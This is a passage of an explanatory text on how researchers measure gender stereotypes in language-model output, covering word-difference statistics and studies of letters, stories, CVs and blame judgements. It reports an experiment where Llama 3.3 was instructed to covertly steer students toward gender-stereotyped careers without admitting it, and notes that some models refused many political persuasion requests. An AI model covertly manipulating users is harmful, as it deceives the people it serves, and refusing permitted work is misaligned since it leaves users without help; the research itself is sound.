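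The 92% is also probably too high for ordinary text. GPT-3.5 wrote the training and test sentences to be agentic or communal, but real biographies include sentences like "She was born in Leeds", which is neither, and "She founded a hospice", which is arguably both. A classifier trained on these two labels also can't detect differences in anything else. If a model praised the looks of every woman and no man, the classifier would have to label each compliment agentic or communal, and the results might not show the pattern.

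### Changing only the gender

All these measures work best on counterfactual pairs, which are two texts or prompts that are identical except for the gender of the person described. In real reference letters, the candidates' records also differ, so a comparison has to allow for that.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, used this design to study feedback on schoolwork. They gave four models 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14, and asked for comments that would help the student revise. They changed only a short description of the student, such as "The student is female" or "The student is male", so the quality of the essays can't explain any systematic differences in the comments.

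The models often praised students more and criticised them less when the description said that the student was from an ethnic minority, was still learning English or had a learning disability. Tan and colleagues compare this to research on teachers, who sometimes go easy on minority students for fear of seeming racist. Students who get only compliments don't learn how to improve their essays, yet their feedback would get the highest sentiment scores.

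One pair of texts proves very little, because a model usually writes something different each time it gets the same prompt. The athlete who runs marathons and the athlete who teaches dance could differ by chance, so researchers need many pairs. A sensible check is to compare two batches of texts about women to see how much difference chance alone produces.

The effects also depend on how the prompt conveys gender. When Tan and colleagues gave only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent than with an explicit description. A teacher is more likely to paste in an essay with a name on it than to state the student's sex, so tests that use explicit descriptions may exaggerate what happens in practice. But people often do mention gender when they ask for a speech about their mother or a letter for a female colleague.

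A difference between the two texts in a pair isn't always unfair, either. For example, a model might recommend electric shavers to more men than women because men are more likely to grow beards. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, describe two competing standards for fair behaviour: treating every group identically and adapting to each group. The first standard seems clearly right for reference letters with identical achievements, but less obviously right for gift ideas.

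Pairs only produce texts to compare, so researchers still have to choose what to measure. Wang and colleagues used psychological questionnaires rather than word counts. They had three models play companions of different races and answer questions about aggression and submissiveness, including whether they do what is expected even when they don't want to. Asian male characters scored as more submissive than white male characters in all three models. A questionnaire can pick up a stereotype that would sound pleasant in prose, where a submissive person might be called "gentle" or "easy-going". But a character's answers may differ from what the same model writes in a story.

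### Which words separate two sets of texts?

Lists, classifiers and questionnaires can detect only the stereotypes that somebody thought of in advance. Researchers can instead generate one set of texts about women and another about men, then use a statistical test to find the words that distinguish the two sets.

The usual test comes from political science. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion, and showed how the obvious methods go wrong. When they subtracted one party's word counts from the other's, the top Republican words were "the", "of" and "and", because Republicans had said more in total. Comparing each word's share of a party's speech worked better, but very common words still dominated. Ratios favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby"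 were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was 7.4.

Deleting small words such as "the" and "her" before counting is a bad remedy here, though a popular one, because some of them carry meaning. Monroe and colleagues note that "her" has obvious political content in a debate about abortion. They instead compared the odds of each word in the two sets, added background text to steady the estimates, and divided the result by its uncertainty.

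Suppose a word appears y₁ times in a first set of texts with n₁ words in total, and y₂ times in a second set with n₂ words. Let A be the size of the background text and a the number of times the word appears in it. The difference between the two sets is

d = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

Each fraction is the word's odds, its count divided by the count of all other words. Taking logarithms gives a word twice as common in the first set the same score as one twice as common in the second, but with the opposite sign. Including the background is like adding the same A words of typical text to both sets. This makes the two sets more similar, so a word needs a fair amount of evidence to stand out, and it prevents division by zero when a word appears in only one set.

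The uncertainty depends mainly on how often the word appears:

variance of d ≈ 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)

z = d / √variance

Researchers usually call a word significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A word with the same underlying frequency in both sets will cross one of these thresholds by chance about one time in twenty.

The table shows the test applied to invented counts from 10,000 words about women and 10,000 about men. The background is 2,000 words long, and each word appears in it at the same rate as in the two sets combined. "Delicate" appears 35 times in those 20,000 words, so a is 3.5.

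| Word | About women | About men | a | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delicate" | 30 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.37 | 3.6 |
| "the" | 600 | 590 | 119 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| "luminous" | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.40 | 1.3 |

For "delicate", the odds are 33.5/11,966.5 in the texts about women and 8.5/11,991.5 in the texts about men. The first is 3.95 times the second, and the logarithm of 3.95 is 1.37. The variance is 1/33.5 + 1/8.5, or about 0.147, and its square root is 0.384. Dividing 1.37 by 0.384 gives a z of about 3.6, so the difference is statistically significant.

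"The" appears ten more times in the texts about women, but that difference is meaningless when the counts are near 600. "Luminous" has the largest d of the three words, but it appears three times in one set and never in the other, which could easily happen by chance.

The same difference in raw counts can be statistically significant for one word but not for another. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language* compared the messages that Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote for female and male versions of the same requests. "Dear" appeared 12 times in the female set and once in the male set, while "believe" appeared 26 times and 15 times, a difference of 11 for each word. If the two sets were equally long, the test without any background text would give z scores of about 2.4 for "dear" and 1.7 for "believe", so only "dear" would be significant.

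The test also has statistical weaknesses. Even if the sets don't differ, testing 2,000 words with a cut-off of 1.96 should produce up to about 100 false alarms. The formula also counts each use of a word as separate evidence, although a model that has written "delicate" once may well repeat it a few lines later. If every text that used "delicate" used it three times, the 30 uses would come from only ten texts, and the z score of 3.6 should be about 2.1.

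Finding no statistically significant words is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, because small samples rarely produce any. Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o recommend products to imaginary people and found no significant words for Latino people. But they had only 45 responses for each ethnic group, and they don't conclude that the model was unbiased. Tan and colleagues found that their word lists stabilized only after about 300 essays.

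### The study that found "petite" and "resilience"

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) applied the test to flattering stereotypes in generated text. It studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest, but many later researchers have used the same method.

The researchers used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered all 15 combinations of five ethnic groups and three genders (man, woman and nonbinary). For each combination, each of the two models gave 15 answers to each of six versions of the prompt, for a total of 2,700 self-descriptions.

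The descriptions were extremely positive, with sentiment averaging 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers then looked for words that distinguished each group from white people and men, the groups that American texts usually treat as the default. To count for Asian women, for example, a word had to be significantly more common in their descriptions than in both those of white people and those of men. None of the top words had negative sentiment.

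| Descriptions of | Some of the words that set them apart |
|---|---|
| Asian women | "petite", "delicate", "silky" |
| Black women | "strength", "resilience", "beautiful" |
| Latina women | "vibrant", "curves", "rhythm" |
| Middle Eastern women | "modest", "flowing", "hijab" |

Comparing all women with all men would have obscured these differences, because the models described different groups of women with different compliments. Cheng and colleagues link "petite", "smooth" and "almond-shaped" to Western media portrayals of Asian women as exotic and submissive. They link "resilience" to the ideal of the strong Black woman, which other researchers have associated with psychological distress and poor health. Praising a woman for coping with hardship can make the hardship seem normal and make it harder for her to ask for help.

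The study also shows why a word list would have missed these stereotypes. The researchers tried an existing list of stereotypes about Black Americans and found that the models used only its flattering or neutral words, such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5 used words from the list more often when it described white people. Someone relying on the list would have concluded that GPT-3.5 applied stereotypes about Black people more to white people, and would have missed the descriptions of Black women that dwelt on their strength and resilience.

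One reasonable objection to the method is that the prompt itself encourages stereotypes. Someone told to imagine being an Asian woman will assume that being Asian and being a woman are relevant, and will probably mention both. In the earlier study that inspired the prompts, people who imagined being Black wrote more stereotypes than people who described themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that the models used even more words from the stereotype lists than people did, but they could make this comparison only for race.

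The other objection is that the comparison groups can't show whether a word is specific to Black women. The models' use of "resilience" distinguishes Black women from white people and from men, but only a fifth of the men in the study were Black. A word used equally often for all Black people, including men, would therefore pass both tests. To isolate words specific to Black women, researchers would have to compare them with Black men and with other women.

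### When only women are "independent"

Some of the words went against stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, especially Middle Eastern women, and "powerful" and "leader" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect this came from efforts to make the model less biased, but they couldn't check because OpenAI hadn't published enough about its methods.

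The researchers argue that such praise still sets apart the people it describes, even though it looks like progress at first. Their reasoning follows Grice, who held that listeners expect each remark to be relevant. If descriptions of women repeatedly mention independence and descriptions of men never do, readers may conclude that independence is normal in men but worth remarking on in women. The phrase "a brilliant female surgeon" has a similar effect, but in the generated text the implication comes from the contrast between two sets of descriptions.

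The argument is plausible, but the study didn't test what readers infer. Some might conclude that women are independent, which would weaken the stereotype. The argument also allows models to keep calling women independent if they use the word equally often for men. If it appeared in 20% of women's descriptions and 20% of men's, it would no longer distinguish them. If a developer added "independent" only to the women's descriptions, the two sets would still differ, but in a new way.

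### Do newer models use the same words?

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), Lutz, Sen and colleagues repeated the analysis with five open models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3. "Petite" and "delicate" were still among the ten most frequent distinguishing words for Asian women, as were "strength" and "resilience" for Black women. "Independent" was still on the list for Middle Eastern women two years after Cheng and colleagues noticed it.

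However, "resilience" was also on the list for Black men. These models seem to use the word mainly for Black people, so calling it a stereotype of Black women would be misleading.

Lutz and colleagues also varied the prompts, which helps answer the objection that the original ones invited stereotypes. They stated the person's group outright in some prompts ("a Hispanic woman") and gave only a title and surname in others ("Ms. Garcia"). In some they told the model to play the person, and in others they presented the details as an interview. Names and interviews produced the fewest distinguishing words in all five models. So the method partly measures how a model responds to being told someone's group, and results from one style of prompt may not apply to another. Larger models weren't reliably better, since Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 were among the largest and did worst.

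### From a significant word to a stereotype

The test shows that a word is more common in one set of texts, but not that it expresses a stereotype. Cheng and colleagues found that "beard" distinguished men and "her" distinguished women. Lutz and colleagues found "mi", the Spanish for "my", among the words for Hispanic women, probably because the models sometimes switched to Spanish. They regard the switch as a stereotype, since the prompts were in English, but a reader couldn't tell that from the word alone.

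"Dear" is harder to interpret. It appeared in the messages by Llama 3.3 and again in a second study. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) tested whether a program could guess a library user's sex from a model's replies. For Llama 3.1 in a university library, two programs guessed correctly 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance, and "dear" was by far the most useful word for guessing. It might be the start of a formal letter or a patronising endearment, and we can't tell which from a table of word counts. The pattern didn't appear in the same model's replies for a public library, or in the other two models.

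Someone therefore has to read the words in context. Tan and colleagues first removed words that came from the essay topics, then kept only those that were significant in more than one model. They read how the models had used each word and agreed on its role in the feedback, such as judging the writing or addressing the student. The method is careful, but it relies on the judgement of three people who knew what they were looking for. It would be more convincing if the readers didn't know which set the sentences came from.

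Repeating the analysis on another topic tests whether the same words recur. Tan and colleagues did this with essays on community service and a rock formation on Mars. For descriptions of a student's gender or ethnicity, only 24–38% of the top words were the same for both topics, compared with 63–72% for descriptions of achievement, learning needs or motivation. Many of the words that didn't match were close synonyms, so the themes may be more stable than the words. Still, a claim that a model associates a particular word with women needs support from more than one kind of text.

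Researchers can also ask people who had no part in the study what a word suggests to them. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports that people who rated descriptions of physical features on a seven-point scale reliably associated them with gender, even though the descriptions didn't mention it. The researchers then asked 16 language models the same question. Ratings like these can show that readers connect a word with women, but not whether the connection does any harm or what the word meant in a particular sentence. For example, "delicate" could describe a woman's wrists or the negotiations she was trusted to handle.

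## What do current language models write about women and men?

For *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), Yixin Wan and colleagues asked two early chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and a small open model called Alpaca, to write reference letters for women and men. The letters tended to describe women as kind and great to work with, and men as experts or standouts in their industry, according to *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025).

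Those two chatbots are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since tested newer models on letters, messages, stories, CVs and moral judgements, and the results are less uniform. The newest models in the studies below, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025 and already have successors, so the exact figures may not apply to the chatbots people use today. The general problem probably remains, since *StereoTales* found harmful stereotypes in stories by later models.

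### Messages to women and messages to men

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, from January 2026, tested 13 models on 150 requests for persuasive messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts. The researchers sent each request twice, changing only whether the recipient was male or female. Llama 3.3's message persuading a brother to learn a language stressed his career and the skill he would gain, while its message to a sister stressed spending time together.

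Another model, GPT-4o, compared the two messages in each pair on 19 qualities, using a scale from −3 to 3. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for whichever message came first. The 13 models showed the same broad pattern: messages to women were more affectionate, polite and communal, and relied more on emotion, while those to men were more direct and agentic, and relied more on logic. The overall gap was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1, so newer models don't necessarily treat the sexes more alike.

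People can disagree about how much of this is unfair. Someone who types "my female coworker" may want the reply to reflect her sex, and many people would be glad to hear that a sibling wants to spend time with them. But the model had no information about the sister except her sex. If she cares more about her career than her brother does, the model used the wrong argument for both of them.

### Who appears in a story?

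Chen and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a person with a given job, without specifying the person's gender. They collected 75 openings for each of 106 jobs from each model and used software to infer the main character's sex from the name. Most models made the main character a woman in 65% to 80% of the stories, and some did so more often. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 of the jobs, while men did so in only five.

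The models moved nearly every job towards women but mostly kept the order of jobs from most to least male, so stereotypes about which jobs suit women remained. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs by how often each model gave them to men, then compared the rankings with American employment figures and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the employment figures. For GPT-4o mini, for example, the rank correlation was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.59 with employment, where 1 means an identical order.

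Children's stories gave the opposite result for the number of women. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* collected nearly 150,000 of them from five models and counted names and other gendered words. When the prompt specified no character traits, about 72% of the gendered words in the average GPT-4o story were male.

GPT-4o wrote mostly about women in one study and used mostly male words in the other. The studies used different tasks and different measures. Chen and colleagues looked only at the main character, while the other researchers counted every gendered word, so a story about a girl with a father, two brothers and a king could count as mostly male. Neither result shows that GPT-4o favours women or men in general.

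When the researchers asked for a story involving a stereotypically feminine trait, such as empathy, the male share of GPT-4o's gendered words fell by about 10 percentage points. It rose by about 5 points when the trait was stereotypically masculine, such as assertiveness.

A third study, *From Individuals to Interactions*, gave six models 1,440 prompts about a man and a woman in the same story. Each prompt included a picture and a situation, such as two teammates arguing over a presentation, and the models wrote a short profile of each character and then a story. Five of the six used a larger share of warmth words in the women's profiles, by about 3 to 8 percentage points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash used a slightly larger share in the men's. In a preliminary comparison, the gap was larger when the two characters appeared together than when each appeared alone. This may be because writers describing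 two people together tend to look for a contrast, and sex is an easy one to find.

The women in these stories were warm but not subordinate. They were the main character more often than men, and GPT-4o also tended to give them higher status. The size of the status gap is uncertain, since it was 13 percentage points when one model judged the stories and 25 when another did. Either way, the result doesn't fit the old pattern in which people like women but don't respect them.

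### A prompt that asks for stereotypes

The instructions that a company gives its chatbot can matter more than the choice of model. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a biased assistant would also affect what its users write. They wrote four short biographies of students and made a male and a female version of each, changing only the name and pronouns. They then had Llama 3.3 write career plans for these students, with either neutral instructions to rely only on the student's experience and skills or biased instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs without admitting it.

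Next, 123 undergraduates each wrote a career plan for one of the biographies, either alone or with help from the neutral or the biased assistant. The table shows agency scores, the average share of sentences that Wan and Chang's classifier labelled agentic rather than communal.

| Writer | About men | About women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, neutral instructions | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
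| Llama 3.3, biased instructions | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |
| Students without AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Students with the neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Students with the biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

The biased instructions more than halved the agentic share of Llama's essays about women and hardly changed its essays about men. The students' essays shifted the same way, but less. Of the students who used the biased assistant, 71% recommended a job that fitted the stereotype for the person's sex, compared with 45% of those who worked alone and 39% of those who used the neutral assistant. No student who used either assistant reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions.

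There were only about 20 essays for each combination of assistant and sex, so some of the comparisons are weak. The gap was clearly larger with the biased assistant than with the neutral one. There is less evidence that the gap with the biased assistant was larger than the gap among students who worked alone. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The gap was smaller with neutral help than with no help, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

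The close scores under the neutral instructions don't show that Llama 3.3 is unbiased without them, because those instructions specified what it should base its advice on. It also recommended jobs held mostly by men to 67.5% of the men and the same share of the women. The model treated both groups equally, but it seems to have treated men's jobs as the normal choice for everyone.

The biased instructions were extreme, and few companies would write anything like them. The experiment is best read as evidence that a biased assistant's stereotypes can reach its users' writing. Hossain and colleagues contrast it with a 2023 study of German peer reviews in which no bias passed to the students, probably because the assistant's suggestions showed no measurable bias.

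### German CVs

For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba, turned every combination into a CV. The usual gender difference in agentic and communal words mostly disappeared, and established lists of these words showed no consistent difference between the men's and women's CVs across the models.

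Leininger and colleagues deleted the names from the CVs and converted gendered job titles to a common form, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. A simple program trained on the edited CVs could still often tell whether a CV had originally carried a man's or a woman's name. It was right for 83% of GPT-4o mini's CVs, 88% of Gemini's and 67% of the middle-sized Qwen model's, compared with 50% for guessing.

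Much of this came from *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for "specialist". German also has *Fachmann* for a man and *Fachfrau* for a woman. *Fachkraft* was a strong sign of a woman's CV in all three model families. In GPT-4o mini's CVs, the merged form of *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* pointed to a man, which suggests that the model often called men *Fachmann* but used *Fachkraft* rather than *Fachfrau* for women. Gemini was more likely to call men than women *Profi*, or "pro".

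None of these words is warmer or more flattering than the others, and an employer might not notice the difference. Leininger and colleagues point out that being able to recover someone's sex isn't evidence of discrimination. But CV-screening software could learn that *Fachkraft* is associated with women, and if it had also learned from past decisions that favoured men, it could give the word a lower score.

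### Why do the results differ so much?

One reason is how much the model has to invent. In the reference-letter task, a prompt may contain only a name, an age, a sex and an occupation, so the model has to make up the person's character and achievements. The German profiles contained about 95 answers each on skills and preferences, which left less room for stereotypes. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would be easy to ask one model for a series of letters, adding more facts about the candidate to each prompt.

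The prompts also conveyed gender differently. Requests for the persuasive messages said "male" or "female", while the CV prompts gave only a name. In Tan and colleagues' study of school essays, names had weaker effects than explicit statements of gender.

The language a model writes in affects which gender differences can appear. An English CV can call anybody a specialist, so the German contrast between *Fachmann* and *Fachkraft* can't arise. A German writer has to decide how to handle gender in almost every job title, and a model can make that decision differently for men and women even if it praises them equally.

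### Do models that reject sexist statements write fairer letters?

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI). It also had 16 of them write reference letters for a woman called Kelly and a man called Joseph, in three age groups and eight occupations. Asking a model for its opinions, as the ASI does, would be a much quicker test than reading its letters.

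The researchers counted words in five categories. They expected agentic, ability and "standout" words to appear more often for men, and communal and "grindstone" words more often for women. For each category, they divided the odds of such a word for the sex the stereotype predicts by the odds for the other sex, then averaged the five ratios. A score of 1 would mean no difference overall. All 16 models leaned towards the stereotype, with scores between 1.42 and 1.75.

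Models with lower sexism scores on the questionnaire did not write less gendered letters. If anything, they wrote more gendered ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but the highest score for gendered letters, with lines such as "Her warm and generous spirit makes her a beloved member of our community." By contrast, Jung and colleagues cite research linking ambivalent sexism in people to harsher evaluations of female job applicants.

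The researchers suggest that a blunt questionnaire item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safeguards, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. Some of the questionnaire scores were also unstable. When they reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer only 19% of the time, compared with 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Pronouns may account for some of the apparent bias in the letter scores, because the list of communal words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Suppose two 400-word letters are identical except for the pronouns, and each has 12 communal words, 10 possessive pronouns and 4 object pronouns. The software would count 26 communal words in the woman's letter and 16 in the man's, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.7 for that category. If the other four categories showed no difference, the overall score, which is the average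 of all five, would be about 1.13 instead of 1. The pronouns could also affect the ranking of the models, because some may write "her" where others repeat "Kelly".

Another difficulty is that Jung and colleagues compared the letters with an overall ASI score, which combines hostile and benevolent sexism. Calling a woman warm and generous has little to do with hostility, so the benevolent items alone might have predicted the letters better. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat a good questionnaire score as a sign that a model writes fair letters.

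### Verdicts that favour women

Models can also be biased in women's favour when they judge behaviour. For *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the poster's gender and the other person's (male or female). Four models then judged whether the poster was to blame.

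| Model | Verdicts that changed with gender | Share of changes favouring women | Net shift towards women | Odds of blame when the second person was a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2% | 2.7 times higher |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8% | 9.2 times higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7% | 3.5 times higher |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4% | 8.1 times higher |

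The first column exaggerates the influence of gender, because models sometimes give different verdicts on the same text. When Sharma and colleagues ran identical posts five times, 7–10% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts differed from its usual one. Random changes should favour each sex about equally often, so the net shift, about two to five verdicts per hundred comparisons, is a better measure.

The odds in the last column look much more dramatic, but they mostly multiply small numbers, because the models seldom blamed the poster. If a post had a 1% chance of a guilty verdict when the second person was a man, odds 9.2 times higher would raise that chance to about 8.5%.

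The poster's sex mattered less than the sex of the other person, whom the models were not judging. Making the poster a woman cut the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. In one example, a man refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted that the degree was worth the rent and debt. None of the four models blamed him when the partner was a man, but three did when the partner was a woman.

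Changing the partner's sex in that example also turns a gay couple into a straight one, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that weren't about romance. A female second person still raised the odds of blame in all four models, by a factor of about 2 to 4.

This favouritism partly resembles benevolent sexism. On scales from 1 to 10, the models rated women in the second role as needing 0.3 to 0.5 points more protection than men in the same role, and as having about 0.2 points less control over the situation. They also rated the women as more reasonable and less responsible for the conflict. But higher ratings for harm, sympathy and reasonableness predicted verdict changes in a woman's favour more consistently than ratings for vulnerability or need for protection did. Protectiveness towards women therefore explains at most part of the favouritism.

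The forum's users had also blamed the poster in 44% of the posts where Llama switched to blaming the poster once the second person was a woman, compared with 17% of the posts where its verdict stayed the same. In some cases, then, the model may have been too lenient when a man was affected rather than too harsh when a woman was.

### Women, men and caring jobs

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) asked six small open models to act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Half of the 40 job adverts used agentic words, such as "competitive", and half used communal words, such as "supportive". The male and female candidates had identical qualifications.

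| Candidate | Agentic adverts | Communal adverts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic wording lowers women's scores, which is true in comparison with communal wording. But women scored only 0.13 points below men under the agentic adverts, and 0.42 points above them under the communal ones. The models therefore favoured women for communal jobs more than they disfavoured them for agentic ones. That can still hold women back if a job site keeps recommending care work to them and that work pays less.

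The adverts also described different kinds of jobs, with titles such as "Regional Director" in the agentic adverts and "Patient Care Coordinator" in the communal ones. When the researchers hid the titles, women's scores still differed by 0.69 points. When they showed only the titles, there was no significant difference. This suggests that the difference came from the descriptions, but those contain a lot of information about the job as well as reflecting the advert's style. A cleaner test would describe the same job in both styles.

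The effect on women disappeared when the models played job seekers instead of recruiters. "Female" job seekers rated their interest in the agentic jobs at 8.35 and in the communal jobs at 8.47, a difference that could easily be chance. But in the experiments on human readers, masculine wording made jobs less appealing to women, so a model playing a woman may be a poor guide to how women react.

### Where do these patterns come from?

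The most obvious source of these differences is the training text. A language model learns to predict words from a vast amount of human writing, and the books and letters described earlier praise women and men differently. In the story results, the models' ranking of jobs was closer to people's beliefs than to employment figures, as we would expect if the models learned from what people write.

Larger models also seem to reproduce stereotypes more faithfully. In the children's stories, the researchers checked whether each trait made characters more likely to be the sex that psychologists associate with it. The smallest DeepSeek model matched those associations 51% of the time, which is about chance, the middle one 58% and the largest 64%. But none of these studies trained the same model on different texts, which would be the best way to show that the training text is responsible.

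Companies then train their models further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that this stage produced the surplus of women in the job stories. Their evidence is that 82% of the stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model without this training, had a male main character. That is suggestive, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text. Comparing one model before and after the extra training would be much more informative.

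Human ratings might also preserve flattering stereotypes. Barreto and Ellemers found that people are less likely to recognise benevolent beliefs as sexist than hostile ones, so raters may see nothing wrong with a letter that calls a woman warm and generous. This is plausible, but none of the studies here examined the ratings.

Safeguards against offensive content seem to let most praise through, as the refusals in *Redirected, Not Removed* suggested. The persuasion study also suggests this. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused to write political arguments aimed at women or at men so often that the researchers had to leave them out of that test. But all three wrote every personal message, with the usual differences between the sexes. These safeguards don't create flattering stereotypes, but developers who rely on them will miss most of the problem.

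### What reduces them?

The simplest remedy is to leave gender out of the prompt when it doesn't matter. Leininger and colleagues advise job seekers to omit their names when they ask a model to write or improve a CV. A referee could likewise ask for a letter about "the candidate" and add the name and pronouns afterwards. This wouldn't help if other details, such as membership of a women's football team, revealed the candidate's sex.

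Instructions may also help. Llama's career plans for men and women were almost equally agentic when it was told to rely on experience and skills. But Hossain and colleagues didn't test the model without any instructions, so we don't know how much the neutral instructions helped. In the children's stories, asking GPT-4o for one particular trait or type of ending lowered the male share of its gendered words from about 72% to 64% on average, but asking for stereotypically masculine traits raised it.

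The biased instructions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment made women sound less agentic but didn't change how men sounded, so toning down the praise for men wouldn't have helped. Improving the model may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Connor Baumler and Hal Daumé in which people wrote stories with the help of suggested words, and the stories remained stereotypical even when the suggestions went against the stereotype.

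Further training can change what a developer measures without changing the rest. If Chen and colleagues are right about the cause, it led models to write many more female characters but kept much of the old ranking of jobs. Efforts at fairness can also overshoot. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi used adverts that stressed diversity and equal opportunity, the models scored white candidates 7.16 on average, compared with 8.26 to 8.45 for equally qualified Asian, Hispanic and Black candidates.

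Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend that employers test an advert before publishing it by running it through the model with candidates who differ only in sex or race. The same approach would work for letters and CVs if the test covered more than one kind of word. In the German CVs, a check for communal language would have found no consistent pattern, and *Fachkraft* would have looked like good inclusive practice. But the word indicated that a candidate was a woman, because the models used it much less often for men.

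## Can a classifier tell a sexist compliment from an ordinary one?

Researchers found the *Fachkraft* pattern by comparing thousands of CVs, but a forum moderator usually has to judge one post at a time. A classifier could help if it reliably separated "smart for a girl" from "smart". Some classifiers score high on such tests, but the scores mean less than they seem to because of which texts the researchers chose and how people labelled them.

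Researchers usually report two measures. Recall is the share of sexist texts that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. A program that flags everything has perfect recall and terrible precision, so researchers combine the two into an F1 score from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

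### The first collection of sexist compliments

Earlier detectors had learned from hate speech, which contains few compliments. Jha and Mamidi therefore searched Twitter for phrases and hashtags such as "smart for a girl", "as good as a man", "love of a woman" and #womensday. From 95,292 tweets, they hand-picked 7,205 that expressed one of the benevolent beliefs in Glick and Fiske's theory. Only 712 of these were unique, because most were retweets. Three other people checked the labels and agreed well (0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

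For comparison, Jha and Mamidi took 2,254 hostile tweets and 7,129 non-sexist ones from an existing hate speech collection. Sentiment software rated 83% of the benevolent tweets positive, 86% of the hostile ones negative and 77% of the non-sexist ones neutral.

They then trained several classifiers to sort tweets into the three categories. The best, FastText, had an F1 score of 0.87. Since each tweet had exactly one label, this is the share of tweets it labelled correctly. If the test tweets had the same mix as the whole collection, a program that labelled every tweet non-sexist would have scored 0.71.

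The best F1 score reported for benevolent tweets alone is 0.80, from a simpler program that classified tweets only by which words they contained. The program had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.69, so it was rarely wrong when it flagged a tweet as benevolent, but it missed almost a third of the benevolent tweets.

That precision is weak evidence of how well the program handles ordinary compliments, because only 7% of the non-sexist tweets used for comparison were positive in tone. The program mostly had to separate sexist compliments from neutral remarks about other topics, which is much easier than telling "smart for a girl" from "my sister is so smart".

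The search phrases also made the task easier. With small words removed, the most common three-word sequences in the benevolent tweets included "think like man" and "act like lady". Many of these tweets were probably quoting the title of a dating guide, *Act Like a Lady, Think Like a Man*. A program can find them from the title alone, without learning anything about stereotypes, and then fail on a compliment that uses none of the searched phrases. Jha and Mamidi acknowledge that their search probably missed many forms of benevolent sexism.

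### Were the tweets sexist?

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Call me sexist, but*, had people relabel 678 of the benevolent tweets using new instructions based on psychological questionnaires about sexism, including the ASI. A tweet could count as sexist for what it claimed, such as a stereotype or a rule about how women should behave, or for abusive wording. Five online workers who had passed a test labelled each tweet, and it was classed as sexist if at least three of them judged it so.

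Only 183 of the 678 tweets (27%) passed. The rate was higher for the hostile tweets, but the workers still judged only 41% of a sample to be sexist.

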